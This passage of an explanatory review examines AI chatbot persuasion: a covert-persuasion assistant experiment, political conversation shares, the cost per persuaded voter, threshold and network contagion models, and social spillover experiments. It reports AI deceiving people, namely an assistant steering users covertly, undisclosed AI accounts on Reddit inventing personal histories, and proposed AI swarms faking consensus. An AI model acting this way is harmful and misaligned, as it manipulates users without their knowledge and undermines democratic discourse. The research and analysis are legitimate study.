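Some users noticed the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the platform 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on seeming biased. People who had the overt conversation rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated its neutral chatbot. The covert group was also 0.11 standard deviations less willing than the control group to recommend the platform or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially, and more so if the company pushed harder.

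The evidence of commercial harm is weaker than the evidence that the effect is small, though. Users' ratings differed by little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The covert group reported about as much trust in the platform as everyone else and sent about as many messages. They were paid to use the platform, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary customers would leave.

Several features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Views on basic income should be easy to change, the payments kept participants talking, and the researchers steered conversations towards economics. Velez and colleagues would expect even less persuasion on abortion or a presidential race. A company trying to shift users generally to the left or right would have more opportunities, but its slant would also appear across many subjects, where outside auditors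 could find it.

Other features of the study limited the assistant's persuasiveness. It brought up basic income only briefly and at most once per conversation. The researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. Participants had known the assistant for only a month and knew the study might show them persuasive material. Because the first result was so small, the team cancelled a planned follow-up, and nobody knows how long the covert effect lasted.

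### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

If covert persuasion works mainly when users raise the subject, its reach depends on how often they do. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Most produced an explanation, an analysis or a summary.

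Elections increase the political share of conversations. In the eight states in the data that held primaries in May, that share rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later. By September, elections and voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation made up 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

According to the same source, 5.75% of conversations touch on politics, public policy or social issues, eleven times as many as are about elections. Someone who has ten conversations a week, with the average mix of subjects, would have one about elections every 20 weeks and one in the broader category about every 12 days. A chatbot designed to influence votes would therefore have few opportunities, but one designed to shift attitudes to welfare or policing would have many more.

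These figures are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people talk about politics. A few enthusiasts may account for many of the political conversations. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure may have no opinion on it yet, so a slanted explanation could influence them a good deal. Claude's users may also differ from other chatbots' users, since their most common requests concern business and homework.

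### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular assistant has to pay for attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combined the receive and accept steps into a single cost. The study first compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

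They then tested what it costs to get someone into a conversation. They bought ads on Meta's social networks inviting people to chat, ran a second version that offered $1 for taking part, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of one contact divided by the chance that it persuades someone. For Prolific, that is $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48.

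| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta invitation to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta invitation with $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

This calculation comes from the 2025 preprint. The version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 gives $48 to $75 for chatbots and the same $100 for traditional methods, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

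The chatbot's price advantage depends on how much of the chatbot's and the video's effects Chen and colleagues assumed would survive outside a survey, where people aren't told to pay attention. They asked 12 experts to estimate this for the video. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1%, because campaign effects in the field are often minimal and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed 100%. At the experts' median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530.

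People who accept an invitation to chat have chosen to pay attention, unlike people waiting for a YouTube video, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the paid participants engaged with it more than the people who came through Meta. The figures are more useful as an example of how to do the calculation than as evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

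The response to the invitations is firmer evidence because the researchers observed it directly. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 offer, 73, or fewer than one in a hundred, had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. Even if each of those conversations had the full 5-point effect, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.04 percentage points, roughly the same as the researchers' most pessimistic assumption for the video.

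The number of people a campaign can reach also limits how many votes it could win. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, even if only 1% of the video's effect survived. Showing the Meta invitation to 130 million adults would in theory win 57,000 votes, assuming the response rate held across half the adult population. That rate might well not hold, because a university ran these advertisements, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

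Newer models are better at the accept step, which is persuading people who receive the message. In their later benchmark, Chen and colleagues found chatbots clearly more persuasive than campaign videos, which the earlier models were not. A model with twice the lasting effect would halve the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter, but it would not make anyone more likely to click on the invitation.

### Whether reach matters more than persuasiveness

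The 2026 essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure and persuasiveness both matter in principle, but exposure varies far more in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and moves each by 1 point, for a total of 1,000 points. Tripling its persuasiveness would raise the total to 3,000, while reaching a hundred times as many people would raise it to 100,000. Differences between chatbots seem closer in size to the increase in persuasiveness. Given the same plain request to persuade, the most persuasive of the four models in Chen and colleagues' second experiment had about twice the effect of the least persuasive.

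The argument is sound as arithmetic, but it holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that wider reach doesn't reduce persuasiveness. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, found that online video advertisements with a million more views were on average 10% less persuasive. The extra views more than made up for this loss until an advertisement reached three to four million views, after which the loss outweighed the gain.

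Comparing influence by the number of people exposed also requires exposure to mean the same thing in each case. A 54-word aside and a sustained argument are different treatments, and the basic income experiment suggests that the difference between them can be large. A passing remark to a million people may therefore not have more influence than a long conversation with a thousand, although the essay's logic implies that it would. Variation in persuasiveness looks small partly because studies tend to compare messages of the same kind.

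Finally, some persuaders already have an audience. A company whose assistant millions of people use every day doesn't need to pay for their attention, and two well-funded campaigns may both reach every voter they want. When exposure is fixed, tripling persuasiveness triples influence, so a more persuasive model matters most when the persuader already has an audience.

Claims about whether AI itself will widen exposure are predictions. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, because making text easier to produce doesn't make people more interested in reading it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Text messages may get around this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that political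 campaigns send billions of them each election cycle, and that volunteers already use messaging platforms for two-way conversations with voters.

### A covert test on Reddit

Another way to reach people is to join arguments they have already started. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that a model had written the replies.

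*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that AI replies won a delta 17% of the time when the model saw only the post, and 18% when it also had personal details about the poster. Replies from a model trained on the forum's past winning replies won one 9% of the time, and human replies about 3%. Nobody had paid the posters to take part, so the result shows AI can be persuasive outside a survey.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If posters were more likely to delete discussions that had annoyed them, the remaining posts make the AI look more persuasive than it was. If none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, the AI's rate would fall from 18% to about 8%. That is still well above the human rate of 3%, though a fair comparison would adjust the human figure in the same way.

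A larger problem is that the comparison with humans was not randomized. Every post in the study received an AI reply, and only the type of reply was assigned at random. Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts, as judged by another model, while the human figure includes anyone who wrote a quick objection. A comparison with skilled users is fairer. The personalized replies had a higher success rate than 98% of users who had earned at least 30 deltas, which suggests that the AI was very persuasive.

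However, the study had no comparison group of posts without AI replies, so it can't show how many people changed their minds because of the AI. A poster might otherwise have given the delta to a human who made the same point an hour later. A delta also doesn't record how far the poster's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

The Reddit and basic income results conflict less than they appear to, because people on r/ChangeMyView choose a subject, write out their view and ask strangers to argue against it. Posters therefore receive the arguments, a step the covert assistant often failed to achieve. Few people post there, and those who do may be unusually open to argument. But a public reply can also reach other readers of the discussion, and the researchers counted only its effect on the original poster.

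The study's methods caused an outcry when the researchers disclosed them in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and a researcher had checked every reply for harmful content before it was posted. But the forum's users had not agreed to take part, and a model had inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The forum's moderators complained that the experiment broke their rule against undisclosed AI content and that some replies had invented personal histories, including one of being a rape victim. The researchers decided not to publish the study formally. Velez and colleagues avoided most of these objections by warning participants that they might encounter persuasive material, but the warning may have made them harder to persuade.

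## Theory of opinions that need several sources to spread

A worker may think a strike is justified and still wait for half the workforce to walk out before joining. Someone could correctly measure how each worker responds to one persuasive message and still mispredict the strike. Sociologists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and their models explain how accurate tests of individual persuasion can lead to wrong predictions about a population.

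### Thresholds in a crowd

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person by a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, and people who mind that risk more have higher thresholds for joining.

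Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of rioters a person needs to see before joining in. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted. One rioter is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 join in. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters.

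The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

The average susceptibility that a persuasion test estimates can therefore be a poor guide to what a group will do. If one chatbot lowers the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people in the second crowd by 10 each, the crowd's average falls by 5, but there is still only one rioter. If another chatbot instead lowers a single person's threshold from 2 to 1, the average falls by only 0.01, which makes this chatbot 1/500 as persuasive by that measure, but all 100 people riot.

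This example is finely balanced, and real crowds are unlikely to have exactly one person at every threshold. But Granovetter found similar jumps with a more ordinary distribution. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100, about six people join when the standard deviation is just below 12.2. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. The average is the same in both cases, and a slightly wider spread supplies enough people with low thresholds to keep the process going.

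When Granovetter's team also gave friends more weight than strangers in simulations of the first crowd, the most common result was one rioter instead of 100. The basic model assumes that everyone watches everyone else, which is reasonable for a public square but not for a country.

### Cascades through a network

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a model in which people see only their neighbours in a network, and each person adopts an idea once the share of those neighbours who have adopted it reaches that person's threshold. With a threshold of 18%, someone with five neighbours will adopt the idea after one of them does, because one in five is 20%, while someone with six neighbours needs two.

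People who adopt after a single neighbour does are the early adopters. A few initial adopters can set off a very large cascade only if the early adopters form a connected group that extends through the network. Let p_k be the share of people who have k neighbours, ρ_k the share of those people who are early adopters, and z the average number of neighbours. In a large random network, the condition is

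Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z.

If everyone has four neighbours, this simplifies to 3ρ > 1. Someone who has just heard the idea from one neighbour can pass it to three others, and for the idea to keep spreading, on average more than one of those three must be an early adopter. So early adopters must make up more than a third of the population. The same reasoning underlies the reproduction number in epidemic models.

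A one-on-one test could help estimate the share of people whom a single source can persuade. It could not show whether those people know each other, because participants are usually strangers. The test would also classify most other people as unpersuadable, although in Watts's model they adopt the opinion later, once several of their neighbours have.

In Watts's model, extra ties give an idea more routes to spread but also make each person harder to persuade, because one neighbour in twenty has less influence than one in five. Near the point where the second effect outweighs the first, the network appears stable almost all the time. In one set of 1,000 simulations, with about six neighbours per person, only one produced a giant cascade, and nothing distinguished its starting point beforehand. Twenty field experiments in towns like that would have a 98% chance of producing no giant cascades.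 However, Watts notes that there is too little data on the sizes of real cascades to say which populations behave this way.

### Why one source may not be enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, separated the number of times a person meets an idea from the number of people it comes from. In a simple contagion, every exposure has its own chance P of succeeding, so the chance of adopting after E exposures is

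1 − (1 − P)^E.

In a simple contagion where each exposure has a 10% chance of passing on an opinion, five exposures give a 41% chance, even if all five come from the same friend. In a complex contagion with a threshold of two sources, five exposures from one friend have no effect because they count as only one source.

They give four reasons why people might need several sources:

- **Strategic complementarity.** Some actions pay off only if others take part. A strike by three people is costly and probably useless.
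- **Credibility.** A surprising story is less likely to be one person's invention if several people tell it. Doctors in a study from the 1960s were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them.
- **Legitimacy.** People who adopt an unusual fashion or join a protest risk disapproval, and the risk is smaller if their friends have already done it.
- **Emotional contagion.** Excitement or anger can build up when people gather and respond to each other.

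A chatbot can probably help with credibility by supplying evidence, though it is less able to replace other people in the remaining three cases. For example, it can argue that a strike is fair, but only colleagues can make it safe to join. Most AI persuasion tests measure private opinions about policy, which seem less likely than public or risky behaviour to need several sources to spread.

### Long ties on a ring

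Long ties usually speed up simple contagion, such as the spread of a virus or of news about a job. Centola and Macy showed that the same ties can slow or stop a complex contagion.

The reasoning is easiest to follow on a small ring of 16 people, numbered in order, each with ties to the two nearest people on either side. Person 4, for example, has ties to 2, 3, 5 and 6. Persons 1 and 2 start with a new opinion, and everyone else adopts it once two neighbours have.

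1. Persons 3 and 16 each have ties to both 1 and 2, so they adopt.
2. Person 4 now has two adopting neighbours, 2 and 3. Person 15 has 1 and 16. Both adopt.
3. The opinion keeps moving one person at a time in each direction and reaches everyone after seven steps.

If a long tie from person 2 to person 9, on the far side of the ring, replaces the tie between 2 and 4, person 3 still adopts. Person 4 then has only one adopting neighbour, person 3, and person 9 also has only one, person 2. The opinion has to travel the other way round the ring, which takes 11 steps. If a second long tie, from 1 to 10, replaces the tie between 1 and 15, that route is blocked too. Persons 3 and 16 adopt, but then nobody else has two adopting neighbours.

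| Ties | If one source is enough | If two sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring | Everyone after 4 steps | Everyone after 7 steps |
| One tie replaced by a long tie | Everyone after 3 steps | Everyone after 11 steps |
| Two ties replaced by long ties | Everyone after 3 steps | Stops at 4 people |

The long ties fail to spread the opinion because each one provides only one source. For the opinion to start spreading in a new part of the ring, two ties must lead to one person there and a third to that person's neighbour, who then has two sources as well. Centola and Macy call this set of ties a wide bridge. With a threshold of three, the bridge needs six ties. *Complex contagions*, a 2022 review of this research, adds that wide bridges can cover great distances, because groups of friends on social media can link distant communities through many ties.

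In larger simulations, with 40,000 people who each had eight neighbours, Centola and Macy found that a moderate number of long ties sped up complex contagion with a threshold of two. But the contagion stopped spreading once about 10% of ties were random. With a threshold of three, it stopped spreading at about 3%. In every run the contagion reached either at least 99% of people or fewer than 1%, so an average over runs with both outcomes would match none of them.

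In 2007, Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges. Centola later tested the effect of clustering in experiments with people.

### Adoption by chance

The ring model assumes that nobody adopts after hearing from only one person. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) showed how much the model's results depend on this assumption by giving people with one adopting neighbour a small chance of adopting.

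In the ring with two long ties, where the opinion stopped at four people, six others have exactly one adopting neighbour. If each of them has a 5% chance of adopting at each step, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. Any one of the six can restart the spread. For instance, if person 4 adopts, person 5 has two sources, 3 and 4, and the opinion continues round the ring. The average delay is only about four steps.

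In larger networks, long ties help an opinion spread if people occasionally adopt it from a single source. These chance adoptions let the opinion spread from neighbour to neighbour until it covers a long stretch of the ring. So many long ties lead out of that stretch that two of them will probably reach the same distant person, and the opinion starts spreading there too. For a threshold of two sources in a population of n people, Eckles and colleagues proved that long ties speed up the spread if the chance of adopting from one source is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million people. In a simulation with 1,000 people, a chance of 0.74% was enough.

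Those small probabilities add up because people get a new chance to adopt at every step. Someone with a 0.74% chance per step has a 52% chance of adopting within 100 steps. The model therefore allows one persistent source to persuade most people eventually, which Centola and Macy had ruled out by assumption.

The evidence on real behaviour favours Eckles and colleagues. Studies of how products and behaviours spread, including those cited in support of complex contagion, find that a substantial share of people adopt when only one of their contacts has done so. An additional adopting contact raises the adoption rate, but by less than a factor of five. The team also used assumed adoption rules to simulate contagion on five collections of real social networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda to Facebook friendships at American colleges. Randomly replacing 10% of the ties sped up the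 spread in all five.

The result also requires people to stick with what they have adopted. Centola and Macy had tried uncertain thresholds and still found that long ties slowed the spread. In their model, people reconsidered at every step, so someone who adopted by chance while surrounded by non-adopters was likely to drop out again. Eckles and colleagues agree that long ties lose their advantage if adoption is that easy to reverse. They think it usually isn't, since many of the decisions in question, such as purchases, are hard to undo.

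Opinions changed by a chatbot may be easier to reverse than purchases. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded, and whose friends all still disagree, is much like the isolated adopter who drops out. How much this matters depends on whether one of those friends adopts the opinion before the persuaded person loses it, and nobody has measured that for AI persuasion.

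### Reach and reinforcement

In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) put both sides of the debate into one model. A person adopts with probability p₁ at each exposure until the number of different sources reaches a threshold, and with an equal or higher probability p₂ from then on. Setting p₁ to 0 and p₂ to 1 gives Centola and Macy's strict threshold, while setting the two equal gives a simple contagion.

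Random ties give an opinion wider reach, while clustered ties provide reinforcement from several sources. Wan and colleagues simulated both kinds of network across all combinations in which p₂ was at least as large as p₁. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks spread the behaviour to at least five percentage points more of the population than random networks in at most 22% of the combinations. In most of the other combinations, random networks spread it as far or farther.

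The 22% is a share of possible settings, and real opinions could all fall inside that region or all outside it. A more informative finding is that clustering gave this advantage only when p₂ was nearly twice p₁ or more. According to Wan and colleagues, studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

In this model, the probability that a person adopts a behaviour after one exposure, p₁, is close to what a one-on-one test measures. On a random network where everyone has ten neighbours and adopters are influential for one step, a behaviour spreads widely if p₁ is above about 11%. If adopters stay influential for five steps, 2.3% is enough. A persuader that moves only a small share of people in a test could therefore start a widespread change if the people it persuades are as persuasive as it was and keep talking. It would be hard for people to match an AI persuader, since AI was more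 persuasive than even coached debaters in written conversation.

### What a test with one source misses

Suppose one source moves nobody to a new position and three sources move 40% of people. A test with one chatbot would find no effect. That estimate would be correct for one source but badly wrong for people who hear the same view from a chatbot, a sister and a colleague. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

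In persuasion tests so far, single conversations with chatbots have repeatedly moved opinions by several points, so one source is enough to have some effect on those issues, unlike in this extreme case. The more realistic concern is that further sources add more than a researcher would expect. The table compares three hypothetical opinions. In the third row, each source after the first is twice as effective as the first, which is about the most that studies of peer influence usually find.

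| How sources combine | People moved by one source | People moved by three sources |
|---|---|---|
| No effect until the third source | 0% | 40% |
| Each source has the same independent chance | 10% | 27% |
| Later sources are twice as effective | 10% | 42% |

A one-source test gives 10% in both of the last two rows. A researcher who assumed independent chances would predict 27% for three sources, but in the third row the true figure would be more than 1.5 times that.

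The error for a whole population also depends on how many people ever have three sources. Suppose that 5% of a city's residents already voice the opinion in the first row and that everyone has ten contacts. If those residents are scattered at random, only about 1.2% of people have three or more of them among their contacts. Another 0.4% of the city would adopt the opinion in the first round, so the test's estimate of zero would be nearly right. If the same residents all live in one sixth of the city and everyone's contacts are local, 30% of people in that district voice the opinion. About 62% of the district's other residents then have at least three sources, and 2.9% of the whole city would adopt the opinion in the first round, more than six times as many as when the residents are scattered.

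### When many conversations count as one source

Researchers can also overestimate a chatbot's influence by counting repeated conversations with it as separate sources. If people think of the chatbot as one source, three conversations with it will have no effect on an opinion that people never adopt from a single source. A researcher who knows that three sources persuade 40% of people might wrongly predict that the three conversations will do the same. The error would be larger for a company with a million users that counted a month of daily conversations as thirty sources for each user.

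It is unclear whether people count ChatGPT and Claude as two sources or as one kind of machine that has read the same websites. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants exposed to more opportunities for covert persuasion did not shift their opinions visibly further. This is weak evidence that repeated messages from one assistant count only once, because the messages were short and the estimate was imprecise.

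A chatbot's users might also become additional sources for its opinions. If it separately persuades three of Ana's friends and each tells her their new opinion, she hears it from three people. Unless they mention the chatbot, she has no reason to suspect that their opinions have a common origin. This requires no deception, but it works only if one conversation is enough to persuade each friend and the friends then share their opinions. Neither a one-source test on Ana nor a count of her own chatbot conversations would detect this influence.

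### Fabricated agreement

A propagandist could try to supply the extra sources directly. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that one operator could use AI to run thousands of accounts that appear to belong to unrelated people. Each account would keep its own identity and memory, vary its tone and respond to events, while all of them pursued a shared goal with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts were often detectable because they posted similar text at similar times, but these AI-run accounts could write differently in each community.

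The accounts could introduce the same view in several communities and like each other's posts, which would make the view appear popular across political divides. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to influence people because they update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Agreement among many people is informative when they have judged independently, but agreement among these accounts would be no more informative than a single account's opinion. Readers could not tell the difference, and some would then repeat the view to real friends.

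If opinions have thresholds, the fake accounts would not each need to be persuasive. Someone who needs three sources and already has two friends who hold an opinion needs only one more. A persuasion test on any single account could find almost no effect, yet the accounts could still change the opinions of people who were close to their thresholds.

Good evidence supports the first steps in this argument. Experiments have shown that AI can write persuasively, and the University of Zurich's study on Reddit showed that AI-run accounts can persuade some users in a public forum. However, that study measured the success of replies, not the effect of many accounts appearing to agree.

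There is also evidence that people adopt more often when more of their contacts have adopted. Much of it comes from observing friends, who tend to resemble each other and might have made the same choice without influence. The studies also concern people who know each other, so it is an inference that anonymous accounts would count towards someone's threshold as friends do. Centola and Macy give a reason to doubt it, suggesting that people want more confirmation when a story comes from someone socially distant. If a friend counts for twice as much as a stranger, as in one of Granovetter's examples, an operator would need six fake strangers to replace three friends.

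The last step, from individual readers to a whole society, is the least certain. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms recommend and moderate content. They also cite the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of campaigns run by people. But cheaper accounts would not necessarily reach more people, and a thousand accounts that mostly talk to the same few users would give extra sources to people who may already agree.

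Users may also adapt by becoming less trusting. Schroeder and colleagues expect this as people realise how much online speech could come from AI. Fabricated agreement is less likely to fool someone who discounts every unfamiliar account, but real strangers will also find that person harder to persuade.

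## Experiments on spreading through human networks

Friends tend to agree about politics, but they could do so without having influenced each other. People choose friends who resemble them, and friends often live in the same place, follow the same news and face the same problems. Any of these would make their opinions alike.

The similarity between friends' views can be large even without persuasion. Suppose a town has two social circles of equal size, people have friends only in their own circle, and no one persuades anyone else. In one circle 80% of people support a policy, and in the other 20% do. Someone with a supportive friend then has a 68% chance of supporting the policy, compared with 32% for someone whose friend opposes it. A researcher who observed that 36-point gap might attribute it to persuasion.

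Random assignment solves this problem. If researchers send a message to a random half of the town, the recipients come about equally from both circles, and so do their friends. If recipients didn't influence their friends, those friends would hold the same opinions on average as the friends of everyone else. If the opinions of the two sets of friends differ by more than chance would explain, the message must have reached them through the recipients.

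### Clustered networks against random ones

In real communities, clustering goes together with closeness, shared background and many other things, so Centola (2010) built the communities himself in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". People had as many buddies in the random networks as in the clustered ones, but in the random networks those buddies had few ties to one another.

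The study tracked the spread of registration for an online health forum that only participants could join. In each network, the spread started from one person, called the seed. Whenever someone registered, their buddies each received an email inviting them to register too, so a person with three registered buddies received three invitations. Participants couldn't contact their buddies or learn who they were.

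Centola ran six pairs of networks for three weeks each. On average, 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register than the first alone, and a third added a smaller increase. People who registered after more invitations were also more committed. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

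These results support the idea that several sources persuade better than one, but they rule out a strict threshold of two. Each network had only one seed, so if everybody had needed two sources, nobody would have registered. The participants behaved more like the intermediate cases that Wan and colleagues modelled, in which people sometimes adopt after one exposure and are more likely to after several.

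The comparison between networks is also stronger evidence than the comparison between people who received different numbers of invitations. Centola randomized the networks, but the number of invitations a person received depended on what their buddies did. The largest network had only 144 people. In the model by Eckles and colleagues, long ties speed up the spread if people adopt from a single source often enough, and that threshold falls as the population grows. Clustering could therefore speed up the spread in a group of 144 but not in a city.

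Centola expected clustering to matter more for difficult changes, such as starting a diet, than for filling in a registration form. His participants couldn't change their ties, whereas people outside the experiment can. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues, 2025) describes an education programme that altered who interacted with whom, so a campaign may change the network through which its message spreads.

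### Overturning a convention

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to change what everyone else does. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both members typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

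The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of the other five. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the last round. In the five groups with larger minorities, final adoption ranged from 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

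The team explained the jump with a simple model in which players choose the name that would have earned them the most over the roughly 12 rounds they remember. If all the ordinary players still use the old name and confederates make up 15% of the group, a player has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having met the new name in most of the last 12 rounds. At 25%, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches then makes the new name more common, so more players switch. Below the critical size, the occasional switchers soon meet the old name again and return to it. A researcher who studied players one at a time could therefore easily have missed the jump.

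Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the critical size depends on how much people remember, and it rises slightly if people are attached to the existing convention. The larger obstacle to applying the result to politics is that players lost money whenever they disagreed and had no reason to prefer one name to another. People who disagree with their neighbours about immigration can usually keep doing so. The experiment is more relevant to norms about what people may say in public, because people who break those norms face consequences.

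### Passing on the decision to vote

Most experiments on political spillover have measured turnout. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to households with exactly two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling. Nickerson then compared the two groups by the turnout of the other voter in each household, who had not come to the door. Households where someone answers may differ from those where nobody does, and the placebo let him compare only households where someone had answered.

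In both of his experiments, about 60% of the effect passed to the housemate. According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a set of student notes on the paper, canvassing before the 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among people who answered the door and by 6.0 points among their housemates.

Nickerson suggested that housemates might feel pressure to conform, or might find voting easier when they can share a ride to the polls. If the ride is the main reason, the result is weak evidence about how opinions spread, because a ride helps people vote but doesn't change their views on policy. Some housemates may also have overheard the canvasser, in which case part of the 60% was direct persuasion.

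The effect may be much weaker between households. Dahlgaard's *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* cites a 2012 experiment by Sinclair and colleagues, who found similar spillovers from mailings within households but no evidence of spillovers between them.

### The disputed Facebook votes

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reported much more extensive spillover. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million adult Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote. It included a button users could press to tell friends they had voted, and pictures of up to six friends who had pressed it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

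Users who saw a message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no message, while the message without faces had no measurable effect. The researchers defined close friendships as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting.

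From these figures, Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. If that is right, an experiment that counted only the recipients would have missed more than 80% of the effect.

The larger number is harder to trust, partly because it is so imprecise. To see what chance alone could produce, the researchers kept the friendships and votes as they were, repeatedly shuffled the records of who had received which message, and recalculated the friend effect each time. In 95% of these simulations, the estimate fell between about −0.18 and 0.17 points, or roughly −200,000 to 190,000 votes. The actual estimate, 0.224 points, is only slightly above that range.

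*Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) objects to the reshuffling itself. It assumes that the messages affected nobody's voting, even among the people who saw them, but Bond and colleagues had just shown that they did affect those people. Athey and colleagues therefore call the reported p-values, the measures of how easily chance could explain the spillover, "not generally valid". They calculate that, in simple cases, a test of this kind can falsely indicate spillover as often as 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

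They address this by choosing a set of focal people, keeping those people's messages fixed and reshuffling everyone else's. If there is no spillover, other people's messages do not affect how the focal people vote. The researcher can then test for spillover without assuming that the message had no direct effect.

This objection may not matter much for the Facebook study, because the error arises only when the message has a direct effect, and that effect was small, at 0.39 points. But Choi (2014), in *Estimation of Monotone Treatment Effects in Network Experiments*, uses this experiment to illustrate that showing a treatment had some effect does not by itself give a rigorous estimate of its size.

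The estimate of 280,000 also assumes that each friend's message has the same effect, however many other friends received it. Because 98% of users received the message with faces, someone with ten close friends usually had none in the control group, and fewer than one such person in 200 had two or more. The comparison is therefore mostly between people whose ten friends all received the message and people for whom nine of the ten did. Bond and colleagues multiplied that difference by the number of friends to estimate the effect of all ten. If the first few friends account for most of the effect, the true total is larger than their estimate, and if a friend's message has an effect only when many other friends have also received it, the total is smaller.

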